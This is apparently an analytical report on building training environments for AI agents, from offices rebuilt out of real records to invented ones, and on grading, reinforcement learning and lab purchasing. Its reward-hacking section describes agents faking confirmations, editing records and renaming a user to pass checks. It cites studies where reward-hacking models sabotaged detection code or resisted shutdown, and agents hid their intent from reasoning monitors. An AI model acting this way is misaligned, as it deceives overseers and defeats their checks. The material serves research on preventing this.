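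The task can be a short instruction to find another source for the food factory's seals, place the order and tell Anne when they will arrive. The agent has to find the quantity, the deadline and the reserved stock on its own, because the instruction leaves them out. In a good attempt, the agent would read the project file, check the stock table, see the chat message about the reservation, compare Jointec with Rivoal, order 400 seals and write to Anne. The grader then scores the attempt.

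| Step | What Ooak has described | What the published environments add |
|---|---|---|
| Link the records | Orders tied to deliveries, one substitute name per person, knowledge graphs | People create records that fit together |
| Fix a moment | No specific method | Corecraft puts the date in the agent's instructions |
| Hide what came later | No specific method | Little to hide, since an invented firm has no real future |
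| Load the tools | Tools, with a real dataset as the starting point | Working software, and a fresh copy for each attempt |
| Write the task | Many steps and several tools, pitched at the newest models | Experts write the task and how to score it |
| Let the agent act | Agents practise in the environment | A log of each action |
| Score the attempt | Comparison with what actually happened | Programs, checklists and judging models |

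Anyone who uses past events as an answer key has to choose a point in time and hide later records from the agent, so Ooak presumably does both.

### Problems with the records

Suppose the manager phoned Jointec before ordering and learned that it had 400 seals in stock, but the call left no record. An agent that sees only the files has no reason to trust Jointec's delivery date, and may reasonably choose Rivoal or keep asking questions. If the grader marks it down for that, the training discourages caution.

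The builder could drop the task or add the missing fact as an email from Jointec, which would make the task fair but part of the "real" office fictional. Either way, someone first has to discover that something is missing. A simple test is to give an experienced buyer only what the agent can see and ask them to do the job. Xu and colleagues used a related check, requiring whoever wrote a task to prove with screenshots that a successful attempt would get full marks.

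Leaks from the future are harder to spot. Deleting every message dated after 7 February removes the obvious ones, but many business systems store only the latest state of a record, and Ooak mostly receives one-off extracts. An extract made in late 2026 shows late 2026 stock and lists the ticket as "closed". Its supplier list may mark Hydrel "do not use" because of something that happened in April 2025. The builder has to restore these tables to their earlier state using a log of past changes, if the company that supplied the records kept one. File names, version histories and "last modified" dates can also reveal the answer.

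A builder can look for leaks by giving a model only the file names and supplier list, without the messages needed to solve the task properly, and asking it to guess which wholesaler the manager chose. If the model does much better than chance over many tasks, the files probably contain clues that the manager didn't have. Training an agent on that task with the clues left in would do more harm than good, because the agent would learn to look for clues it won't find in a live office.

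The agent may also ask questions that nobody asked in 2025. For example, it might message Anne to ask whether the factory would accept 200 seals now and 200 later, a question the real Anne never answered. TheAgentCompany uses a language model to play each colleague, based on a profile of their name, role, responsibilities and projects. Agents can message these colleagues for information that isn't in the task description.

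Colleagues at an invented firm are defined by their profiles, but Anne is from a real firm, so the model playing her has to guess how she would answer. If it can see the hidden records, it may reveal that Jointec worked out well. If it can't, it may invent a rule about split deliveries that contradicts the client's contract. Its answers can also vary between attempts, so one may succeed because Anne was helpful and another fail because she was vague. The safest design gives her a list of facts she knew by 10:00 on 7 February and has her say she doesn't know anything else. This makes her less realistic, because real colleagues often know more than their emails show.

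The environment also has to supply the wholesalers' replies. If the agent orders from Rivoal, the environment must make up a confirmation, because the real company never received the order. An office built from real records therefore becomes partly invented as soon as the agent does something the staff did not.

### Offices that people made up

TheAgentCompany's websites also contain real data, which Xu and colleagues took from software projects and supplemented with documents they wrote themselves. They used a US government database of jobs to choose the kinds of work, favouring occupations that employ many people at high salaries. They wrote 175 tasks in software engineering, project management, finance, administration and other office work.

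Corecraft has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranty policies and support tickets. People with customer-support experience designed the tasks, and other workers built the rest of the company around those tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, say that every record and tool exists to support varied, difficult tasks. Adding customers wouldn't help if it only produced more copies of the same easy question.

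micro1's mock holding company, called Roots, gives agents practice in financial services and in managing complicated calendars, according to the *Forbes* passage on beSpacific. A holding company owns other businesses, so the setting could presumably accommodate many kinds of work. Surge has a similar plan for Corecraft, whose single invented company can also support tasks in recruiting, marketing and social media.

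Bespoke Labs is another maker of invented offices. Its simulated firms have code, system logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). On the surface, these resemble the records Ooak gets from suppliers.

An invented office avoids most of the problems described in the previous section. Its makers decide what everybody knows, so no phone call is missing from the records by accident. It contains no real employees' private messages, and its makers can publish it for others to inspect. If a task is too easy, they can change the facts.

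Corecraft's builders deliberately made their invented office messy, although the usual complaint about such offices is that they are too tidy. Some timestamps conflict, some records are incomplete, and a search stops at a fixed number of results without warning that there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all of November's orders for a product, it received exactly ten, the most the tool would return at once. It reported them as the full list, although they went back only to 18 November. Corecraft also stores one brand as "VortexLabs", so several models that searched for "Vortex Labs" told a customer that the shop didn't carry the brand's graphics cards.

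Real records still have an advantage, because designers can only add the kinds of mess they think of. Few would invent a client who reserves 150 seals in a chat message and never tells the person who maintains the stock table. A designer who has worked in a warehouse might, which is a good reason to hire people with that experience. Butcher presents Ooak's approach as an alternative to paying experts for scenarios that match the real world less well. Bad scenarios may match it less well, but Ooak also needs people to check its tasks and decide what counts as a good answer.

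Neither real records nor an invented office is clearly cheaper. TheAgentCompany took 20 people about 3,000 hours, or 17 hours per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $1,700 per task. In the earlier resale example, Ooak paid $400,000 for records and $100,000 to process them, so it would need about 290 good tasks from that supplier to match TheAgentCompany's cost per task. It could probably get more tasks than that from a firm with years of linked records. But people built TheAgentCompany in 2024, and today's models could write much of an invented office for far less.

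### Four attempts and three graders

Suppose the agent tries the seals task four times:

- In attempt A, it orders 400 seals from Jointec, as the manager did.
- In attempt B, it orders 400 from Rivoal.
- In attempt C, it orders 250 from Jointec, because it missed the reservation.
- In attempt D, it orders nothing and tells Anne that 400 seals from Jointec will arrive on 20 February.

One grader is a program that checks the order system for 400 seals from an approved wholesaler, with a promised date no later than 24 February. Another is a language model that uses an expert's checklist to check whether the agent's message to Anne names a wholesaler, confirms 400 seals, gives a date before the deadline and mentions the higher price. The last grader compares the attempt with the delivery record.

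| Attempt | Program | Model with checklist | Delivery record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 400 from Jointec | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: 400 from Rivoal | Pass | Pass | Unknown |
| C: 250 from Jointec | Fail | Fails on quantity | On time, but too few |
| D: no order, false message | Fail | Pass | No order to compare |

The table assumes that each message mentions the price. Attempt D shows why grading an action requires checking what the agent did. In Corecraft's training runs, the judging model scores the agent's final response. That works when the response is the work being graded, such as an answer to a customer's question, but it is risky when the response only reports an action and nothing else confirms that the action took place.

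The program costs little to run and gives the same answer every time, but it applies its checks literally. If it looks for one order of 400 seals, it will fail an agent that sensibly orders 200 on each of two days. It also misses any damage it doesn't check for, such as an agent canceling another client's order to free up the 150 reserved seals. A better program compares the whole database before and after the attempt and flags changes that the task didn't require.

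TheAgentCompany mostly uses short programs of this kind to check files, websites, conversations with colleagues and sometimes the agent's list of actions. It uses a judging model when the result is harder to define precisely. Xu and colleagues kept the same version in all their experiments so that a change of judge couldn't affect the scores.

Expert checklists cover more of what makes work good. For a computer order, one of Corecraft's criteria might be whether the agent noticed that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. Mehta and colleagues argue that small factual criteria like this leave a judging model less room for error than a single overall verdict would. That is sensible, but it doesn't show how often the judge is wrong. A buyer should ask for that error rate, measured by having people grade a few hundred of the attempts the judge graded.

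A checklist can also turn one person's reading of a task into the only right answer. In one Corecraft task, a customer asking about graphics cards added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name. Ritchie and colleagues count that as a failure of common sense, because the customer was only helping the agent find the account. They are probably right about what the task's writer meant, but the sentence does sound like a request, and a careful support worker might have asked the customer to clarify.

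### What the delivery record can't settle

Ooak's environments differ from others in using the delivery record to score the agent. Ooak hasn't explained how it scores an agent that does something the staff didn't do.

Attempt B is the difficult one to score. Rivoal was €80 cheaper for 400 seals and promised an earlier date, but nobody placed that order, so the record can't show whether Rivoal would have delivered on time. If the grader rewards only agreement with the manager, it will mark a possible improvement as an error, and the agent will learn to match the staff's decisions rather than improve on them.

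The staff also make mistakes. The manager may have picked Jointec out of habit, without looking at Rivoal's price. The seals arrived on time, so the decision looks good in the record. A grader that scores only the outcome would reward an agent for the same carelessness.

Luck adds more errors. Suppose staff made 100 good purchasing decisions, which work out 80% of the time, and 100 poor ones, which work out 40% of the time. A third of the 120 successes would come from poor decisions, and a quarter of the 80 failures would come from good ones. With thousands of orders these errors would partly average out, but a supplier with 200 employees may have only a few dozen comparable decisions.

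A builder could use Rivoal's deliveries to other firms to estimate how it would have done, but firms don't choose wholesalers at random. They may give urgent orders to the wholesaler they trust most, which then has more late deliveries because its deadlines are tighter. A comparison that ignored deadlines could make the best wholesaler look worse than the others.

The record is much more reliable for facts. The builder can use it to confirm that the project needed 400 seals, that the 150 in stock went to the other client, and that Jointec's seals arrived on 21 February. The builder can put those facts into a program or checklist and have an expert decide in advance which choices were reasonable. Choosing either Jointec or Rivoal would then pass.

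The grader can also score forecasts. Before acting, the agent could estimate the chance that an order from Jointec would arrive by 24 February. Somebody did place that order, so there is a real outcome to score the estimate against. If the penalty is the squared error, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 when the seals arrive on time and 0.64 when they don't. Over many orders, the agent minimizes its expected penalty by giving its honest estimate. Scoring forecasts this way makes better use of history than treating the manager's choice as correct.

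### From scores to training

Mehta and colleagues trained a model in Corecraft with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each attempt at a task with the average score of several attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need the second model that older methods often train to predict how well an attempt should do.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the seals task and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The method subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

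- Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

These numbers set how strongly the training program reinforces or discourages the choices in each attempt. A technique called clipping limits how much one update can change the model.

Every action in an attempt gets the same number. If a passing attempt included a pointless calendar search, that search also gets +1.73. The method relies on repetition to correct for this, because over many tasks pointless searches should appear about as often in failed attempts as in passing ones.

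The size of the adjustment depends on how many attempts pass:

| Passes out of 8 | Each pass gets | Each failure gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Because of the zeros in the first and last rows, the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. If it has a 5% chance of passing, all eight attempts get the same result in about 66% of groups (0.95^8, plus a negligible chance that all eight pass). At a 50% chance, this happens in less than 1% of groups. More attempts help with hard tasks. With 16 attempts, as in Corecraft, the share of groups with identical results at a 5% pass rate falls to 44%, but the lab has to run twice as many attempts. One pass through Corecraft's 1,000 training tasks took 16,000 attempts.

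Sellers therefore aim for medium difficulty. In *Data your model hasn't seen*, the data company Toloka advertises 1,500 tasks that a particular recent model passes one to five times in eight attempts. For another set, in the life and physical sciences, Toloka promises at most one pass in four, which could include tasks that the model never passes.

These pass counts are only a rough measure of difficulty. A task with a true pass rate of 5% still has a 34% chance of at least one pass in eight attempts, so some tasks in a "one to five" set will be harder than they look. The whole set may also be too easy for the next model. Some tasks may look hard only because they are broken. If the files don't contain the deadline, the agent will usually fail, and a seller looking only for low pass rates could mistake the broken task for a challenging one.

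A bad grader can even make an impossible task look ideal for training. If the judging model wrongly passes a quarter of failed attempts at random, about two in eight will pass. Those two then get +1.73 each, and the model being trained learns from the judge's random errors.

Partial credit is another way for the model to learn from hard tasks. During training, Corecraft's score is the share of checklist items the agent satisfies, although a reported pass requires all of them. Suppose that in eight attempts at the seals task, two satisfy four of the five checklist items, three satisfy three, two satisfy two and one satisfies one. Pass-or-fail scoring would give every attempt zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, the mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.194. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the best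 attempts +1.29 and the worst −1.81.

The highest-scoring attempts may have skipped the one item that mattered, placing the order. TheAgentCompany reduces this problem by reserving half of its score for full completion. Under its formula, an attempt that earns four of five points gets 0.4, compared with 0.8 under Corecraft's, and a complete attempt gets 1. Xu and colleagues designed TheAgentCompany's formula to measure agents, but a lab could also use it for training.

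### Reward hacking

Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not the builder wanted it. Attempt D, with its false message to Anne, is reward hacking if the judging model passes it. An agent could also change the deadline in the project file, or edit the stock table so that 400 seals appear to be available. The agent doesn't need to plan such a trick. If it finds one by chance in one attempt out of eight and the other seven fail, that attempt gets +2.65.

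Agents do come up with such shortcuts. In TheAgentCompany, one agent had to ask a particular colleague a question on the chat system. It couldn't find that person, so it renamed another user to match. Xu and colleagues were testing the agent, not training it, so this didn't reinforce the behavior. A training environment could have reinforced it if the grader checked only the recipient's name.

Builders can make it harder for agents to cheat by keeping the grader and its hidden records out of reach, blocking edits to files that the task doesn't involve, and having people read some of the highest-scoring attempts. Corecraft logs everything the agent reads and changes, so a reviewer can see how it reached its answer. Plato, a San Francisco startup that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, checks both the result and whether the agent followed the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in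 *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports the company's claim that this stops agents from gaming the test. It should stop some of them, but an agent can also learn to satisfy a check on its method without doing the work properly.

A model that cheats in training may also behave badly in other ways. The most relevant experiment is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments with known loopholes, taken from Anthropic's own training runs. One way to cheat was to make a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed.

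The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests for quite different kinds of misbehaviour, none of which it had been trained to do. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

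Taylor, Chua and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to please a crude grader. The models then exploited graders in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also gave some harmful answers on unrelated subjects and tried to avoid shutdown. The experiment trained models to imitate written examples, so the Anthropic result is closer to what would happen in a simulated office.

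The Anthropic experiment used programming tasks with known loopholes, and the researchers told the model about them. It doesn't show how often an agent in an office environment would find a loophole unaided, or whether faking an order confirmation would spread to other kinds of misbehavior in the same way. But a lab that buys environments from many sellers can't easily inspect every grader, so it has good reason to test for both.

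MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated almost all the time. They think a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with other harmful behaviour.

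If a lab trains an agent against a monitor that detects cheating, the agent can learn to hide it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a second model, used as a monitor, could spot many hacks by reading an agent's written reasoning. When they lowered the agent's reward for reasoning that revealed a hack, and trained it for long enough, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. A lab can avoid this by using the monitor to find broken graders and fixing them, while keeping the monitor's judgments out of the agent's score.

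Repairing the grader is also the only one of these remedies that makes the agent better at its job. Permission to cheat may keep a model from becoming malicious elsewhere, but the model won't learn to order seals if it spends its training sending Anne false confirmations.

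## Testing whether the records make a better model

Ooak assumes in its sales pitch that an agent will learn more in an office rebuilt from real records than in a cheaper invented one, but it might not. In the *Chief of staff* advert, Ooak Data wrote that teaching models to work takes real enterprise data, and that "you cannot synthesize it". On its early website, it advertised "real data, not synthetic proxies". It gave no test results with either claim.

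As of October 2026, *MIT Technology Review* knew of no published comparison of real-world data with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America. No company appears to have released one for office records by early December.

### The comparison a buyer should want

A lab would make two copies of a model. It would train the first in offices rebuilt from Ooak's altered records and the second in invented offices, using the same amount of computing for each. It would then test both copies on tasks from real companies that neither had seen. It should also test the original model, because otherwise the lab couldn't tell whether both kinds of training helped or neither did.

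| What the lab keeps the same | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One copy was better before training |
| Computing budget | One copy practised more, for example because real email threads are longer |
| Tools, instructions and quality of grading | One copy had fewer software faults or a better grader |
| Difficulty of the training tasks | One copy had more tasks that it always passed or always failed, which teach it nothing |
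| Test companies, new to both copies | One copy had memorized a company's staff, folders and habits |
| Number of training runs, at least three each | One copy had a lucky run |

Software faults can affect a model's score as much as training does. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes repairing the agent's tools before training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. One presentation tool, for example, returned nothing even when it had worked. The repairs and a few helpful prompts raised the model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. If the real offices had the repaired tools and the invented ones didn't, a lab could easily attribute that gain to the records by mistake.

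Someone other than Ooak should build the final test. The copy trained in Ooak's environments would already be adapted to Ooak's file layouts and style of grading, which would raise its score on a test built by Ooak even if real records were no better for training than invented ones.

A lab probably has plenty of synthetic data, so it should also train a third copy on both kinds. Comparing that copy with the synthetic-only copy would show what Ooak's records add to the data the lab already has. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) similarly compares training on real tasks, synthetic tasks and a mixture, for the narrower problem of teaching a system to find the right written instructions for an agent's task.

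Training on each dataset with the same amount of computing shows which one improves the model more, but a lab buying data also has to consider the price. If an invented task costs a tenth as much as a real one, the lab should also compare 200 real tasks with the 2,000 invented ones it could buy for the same money.

### Telling a real gain from luck

Suppose the copy trained on invented offices passes 40% of 200 held-out tasks and the copy trained on real records passes 46%. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or 4.9 percentage points. The six-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time.

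With 2,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, so the same gap is about 3.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 8,000 tests.

Because both copies attempt the same 200 tasks, the lab can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing them task by task. Suppose the real-records copy passes 30 tasks that the other fails, and fails 18 that the other passes. The gap is still 12 tasks, or six points, but its standard error drops to 3.4 points, which makes the gap about 1.7 standard errors. That is better evidence, but still not enough to justify a large purchase.

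Tasks from one company tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the test less informative. If the company has a confusing filing system, an agent that can't handle it will fail many of that company's tasks for the same reason. Suppose the 2,000 tasks come from 40 companies, with 50 tasks each, and results within a company have a correlation of just 0.05. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 2,000 tasks then count as about 580 independent ones, and the gap falls from 3.8 standard errors to 2.1. A buyer should ask how many companies are in a test as well as how many tasks.

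None of these calculations accounts for luck in training. Two copies of a model trained on identical data can score differently because they tried different actions during training, so the lab has to repeat the training as well as the test.

### Results from invented offices

The published experiments support training in simulated workplaces, but those workplaces were fictional. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in Corecraft, a fictional retailer created by Surge AI. After one pass through the tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

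Those 150 tasks came from the same fictional retailer, so the outside tests are better evidence that the model could handle tasks at another company. On τ²-Bench Retail, a customer-service test, its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks across 32 applications, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The share of Toolathlon tasks the model passed in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, so it also became more reliable.

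Surge AI reported wider transfer in August. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks, none involving programming. Its score rose from 22.2% to 31.8% on Toolathlon and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software. The model also ran formal tests of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%.

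Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned general habits, such as keeping track of a goal and checking results. If so, a model might learn those habits just as well from a made-up office as from a real one. But the researchers trained one model once and didn't compare the office tasks with other training data, so their explanation is uncertain.

Mercor's experiment comes closer to a test on unseen companies. Mercor trained a larger Qwen model on 1,928 consulting, investment banking and corporate law tasks that experts had written. It then tested the model on its own benchmark, APEX-Agents, whose 480 tasks take place in simulated companies that weren't in the training data.

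Other groups let AI models write the tasks. In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model search the public web for real files from 65 occupations and invent assignments based on them. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) simulated whole organizations in which AI characters give one another work over several months, and turned some of those requests into training tasks.

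| Experiment | Model | Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6, 357 billion parameters | 1,000 tasks | 150 Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 363 tasks, after 3,000 example solutions | 40 office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Mercor | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1,928 tasks | APEX-Agents, 480 tasks | 16.1% | 27.3% |
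| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 20,000 example solutions | APEX-Agents, 452 tasks | 13.4% | 25.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 2,202 example solutions, then 828 tasks | APEX-Agents | 9.4% | 19.4% |

The APEX-Agents scores come from different test set-ups, so they don't show which training material was best. By the same calculation as before, Mercor's gain is about 4.2 standard errors. The gains on the 40 and 150 held-out tasks are each only about 2.1 standard errors, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger than the measured ones.

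Some smaller models have also improved after training on synthetic data. In *GraphForge* (2026), training on 2,169 synthetic examples improved two Qwen models. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic tasks matched a 235-billion-parameter model on many parts of a customer-service test.

Some of these results are less relevant to Ooak's customers because the models were trained on example solutions. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to imitate GLM-5.2, and it scored 25.2% on APEX-Agents, compared with 29.7% for GLM-5.2. A small model can catch up a good deal by copying a stronger one, but a lab with the strongest model has no better model to copy. Mercor's results and those of Mehta and colleagues are better evidence for such a lab, because both groups used reinforcement learning without example solutions. But their models started well behind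 the best.

None of these experiments used a company's private emails and chats. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Solar Open 2, another AI model, had to invent office tasks partly because real office work is proprietary. The experiments contradict Ooak's claim if it means that synthetic offices can't teach agents to work, but they don't test the narrower claim that real records teach agents more. Mehta and colleagues list a comparison with synthetic tasks as future work, but even that would compare offices invented by experts with more artificial ones.

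### Real data against synthetic data

Tonic.ai, which sells synthetic data, has published an experiment that includes half of the missing comparison. For *Synthetic data is all you need for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it invented a software company with 100 employees and 1,964 emails, then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the invented inboxes. The model's score on other questions about that company rose from 65% to 74%. On real emails from Enron, which it had not seen in training, its score rose from 81% to 86%.

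Tonic.ai's title claims more than the company tested, because it didn't train a second copy of its model on real emails. OpenPipe had earlier trained a model on questions about Enron emails, but it started with a different model. To complete the comparison, somebody would have to train the same Qwen model on Enron emails and test both copies on a third company's mail. Searching an inbox is also much simpler than running a purchasing department.

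The untrained model scored 65% on the invented inboxes and 81% on the real ones. Tonic.ai had deliberately linked facts across several email threads to make harder questions, so the lower score doesn't mean that its invented company was more realistic. But a seller can't assume that real records are harder for a model.

University researchers have directly compared real and synthetic training data on a related problem, teaching a model to recognize when someone would want help from an AI assistant. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. Training on the real data worked substantially better than training on synthetic data.

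The experiment also suggests why synthetic data can fall short. Real people asked an AI for help in bursts, with several requests close together and then a long gap. When Tang and colleagues let a language model decide when to ask, it spread its requests much more evenly. Synthetic office chats could miss similar patterns, such as a burst of messages when a delivery is late.

Still, predicting when students want help depends directly on copying people's habits. Ordering seals depends more on finding the facts and acting on them, which an agent can do well without behaving like the staff. The result makes Ooak's theory more plausible, but company records may not have the same advantage.

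### What Ooak's small models can show

Ooak may be able to run the missing comparison itself, with the small models it uses to test datasets. Vouteau told Shao that Ooak trains one of these models on a set of records and checks whether its scores improve. Ooak hasn't published the models' sizes, its tests or any results.

As Vouteau describes it, the test compares a model before and after training. This can reveal records from which the model learns nothing, perhaps because the environment is broken. Mercor does a similar check by training a model repeatedly on only 32 tasks, which it should be able to master. When the model struggled with tasks that involved editing files, Mercor traced the problem to how the grader compared the files. A rise in score shows that the model learned something, but invented records might have produced the same rise.

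A gain in a small model may also not appear in a lab's largest one. A small model might learn from the seals task to check the chat for reserved stock, but a stronger model may already do that, so the task would teach it nothing new.

Ooak could also make the opposite mistake and reject records that would help train a larger model. Suppose its small model has a 1% chance of passing a difficult task. In a group of eight attempts, it would fail all eight about 92% of the time and learn nothing. A large model that passes 40% of the time would learn a lot from the same task.

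Mercor's models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters each gained 10 to 12 points on APEX-Agents. But the smaller model improved most in corporate law, while the larger one improved most in management consulting. The smaller model also kept more of its gain when Mercor changed the software around the agent. The two models came from different generations of Qwen, so size may not explain all of these differences. Testing records on a small model might therefore give a reasonable estimate of the average gain for a larger one, but a wrong idea of which records are worth buying.

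Ooak would learn more by training models of several sizes on the same records. If the gain fell from 10 points at 9 billion parameters to 6 at 35 billion and 2 at 120 billion, a lab should expect the records to improve its largest model little. A gain that stayed at about 10 points would be a much better sign. Ooak should also train copies of each model on invented records to see whether any advantage of the real records lasts in larger models.

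### How much the best models still have to learn

On OfficeTown's test, published in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.4% of 406 office tasks. Grok-4.7 completed 58.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 50.7%. Wei and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the agent met every required criterion. Newer models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. GPT-5.2, a much earlier OpenAI model, completed 21.2% of the same tasks. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the improvement, if any, came from real company records, so the rise isn't evidence for or against their value for training.

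GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures are often serious, so a company would still have to check its work. It missed at least one critical requirement in 84 of the 404 tasks that had them, or about one in five. If failures were independent, an agent that completes 74.4% of its tasks would complete five in a row about 23% of the time (0.744^5).

GPT-6 Astra, the best model on this test, has more room to improve in design, where it completed 56.3% of tasks, than in finance, where it completed 88.1%. The test included only 13 law tasks, so the model's 92.3% completion rate there is weak evidence that it has little left to learn from the records of law firms, which are among Ooak's suppliers.

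OfficeTown's organizations are simulated, so a model that scores high there may still struggle in a real office. But nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra does worse on real company records. A lab could check this before paying for any training, by having its best model attempt a sample of Ooak's tasks and asking experts to review the failures. If missing files or a bad grader caused most of the failures, the lab should wait for better tasks. If the model is misreading situations that experienced staff handle easily, training on the records may help.

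## Whether AI labs will keep buying

A lab that learns a lot from Ooak's records may still not need more of them next quarter. Ooak sells mostly one-off datasets to a few large customers, so it has to keep winning new orders to hold its run rate at $100 million.

### How the labs buy

Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* compares the market for training environments to the early years of Scale AI, when it sold training data to a few self-driving car developers such as Tesla and Waymo. The main customers now are frontier labs. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, which sells training environments, so it has little reason to exaggerate how few buyers there are.

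In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe how the labs' buying habits differ. In January they believed Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment makers, often as a startup's first customer. They think Anthropic wants many competing sellers so that environments become interchangeable and prices fall. OpenAI bought from fewer companies but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to depend less on outside sellers. At Google DeepMind, researchers on different teams drove the purchases.

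If that is still true, Ooak could find it easy to sell to Anthropic at first but hard to charge it high prices later. At Google, Ooak might have to persuade several teams separately, though losing one of them would hurt its business less than losing Anthropic.

The labs tell sellers little about what they want, and sellers often don't learn how the labs used what they bought. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. One founder they asked found it hard to say how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing example solutions. With so little feedback, a seller can't easily predict the next order.

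Labs can also reuse environments they have already bought. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of simulated websites, paying once for each and using it for later models too. Individual tasks stop being useful sooner. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a lab might discard a task once its model passes it about 70% of the time.

A lab can bypass brokers, as Google did when it bought Spirit's records. micro1 tried to outbid Google with an offer of $12.5 million, but the court approved Google's $10 million purchase. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026) treats micro1's offer as a sign of the growing market for corporate records. SpaceX has held informal talks about buying the records of troubled or defunct startups to train its Grok models, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin,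 2026).

Buying records directly, without a broker, makes most sense when one seller has a huge archive. A lab would have to negotiate 70 deals to get the variety of Ooak's 70 suppliers, and it may prefer to pay Ooak to do that.

### What the labs spend

Barber and Denain's interviews are the best independent evidence on prices. Contracts for training environments were often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A single task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and up to $20,000 in rare cases. A good copy of a complex product like Slack could cost around $300,000.

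Ooak's claimed revenue is high by these standards but possible. At $8.3 million a month, it would earn $25 million a quarter. If three frontier labs split that equally, each would spend about $8.3 million a quarter, near the top of seven figures. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $25 million would buy 12,500 to 125,000 tasks, or roughly 180 to 1,800 from each of Ooak's suppliers every quarter. Producing 180 tasks per supplier looks manageable, especially if several labs buy the same tasks, but 1,800 would be hard to reach unless software wrote most of them.

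Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At that rate, an exclusive buyer would pay $2.4 million to $3 million for the $600,000 dataset in the earlier example. Ooak would need four or five non-exclusive buyers to match that, which is a lot in a market with so few labs. Exclusive sales could therefore be the better deal for Ooak, but they would also tie more of its revenue to a single customer.

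In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. This is the largest spending figure, but it would cover all subjects, including coding, and it is for planned spending, not actual spending.

AI labs spend far more on computing than on training environments. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A billion dollars of environments would be 2.5% of that annual figure, and Ooak's run rate would be 0.25%. The labs can afford to keep buying environments, though they may not need to.

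Demand also comes from outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate covers much more than training environments.

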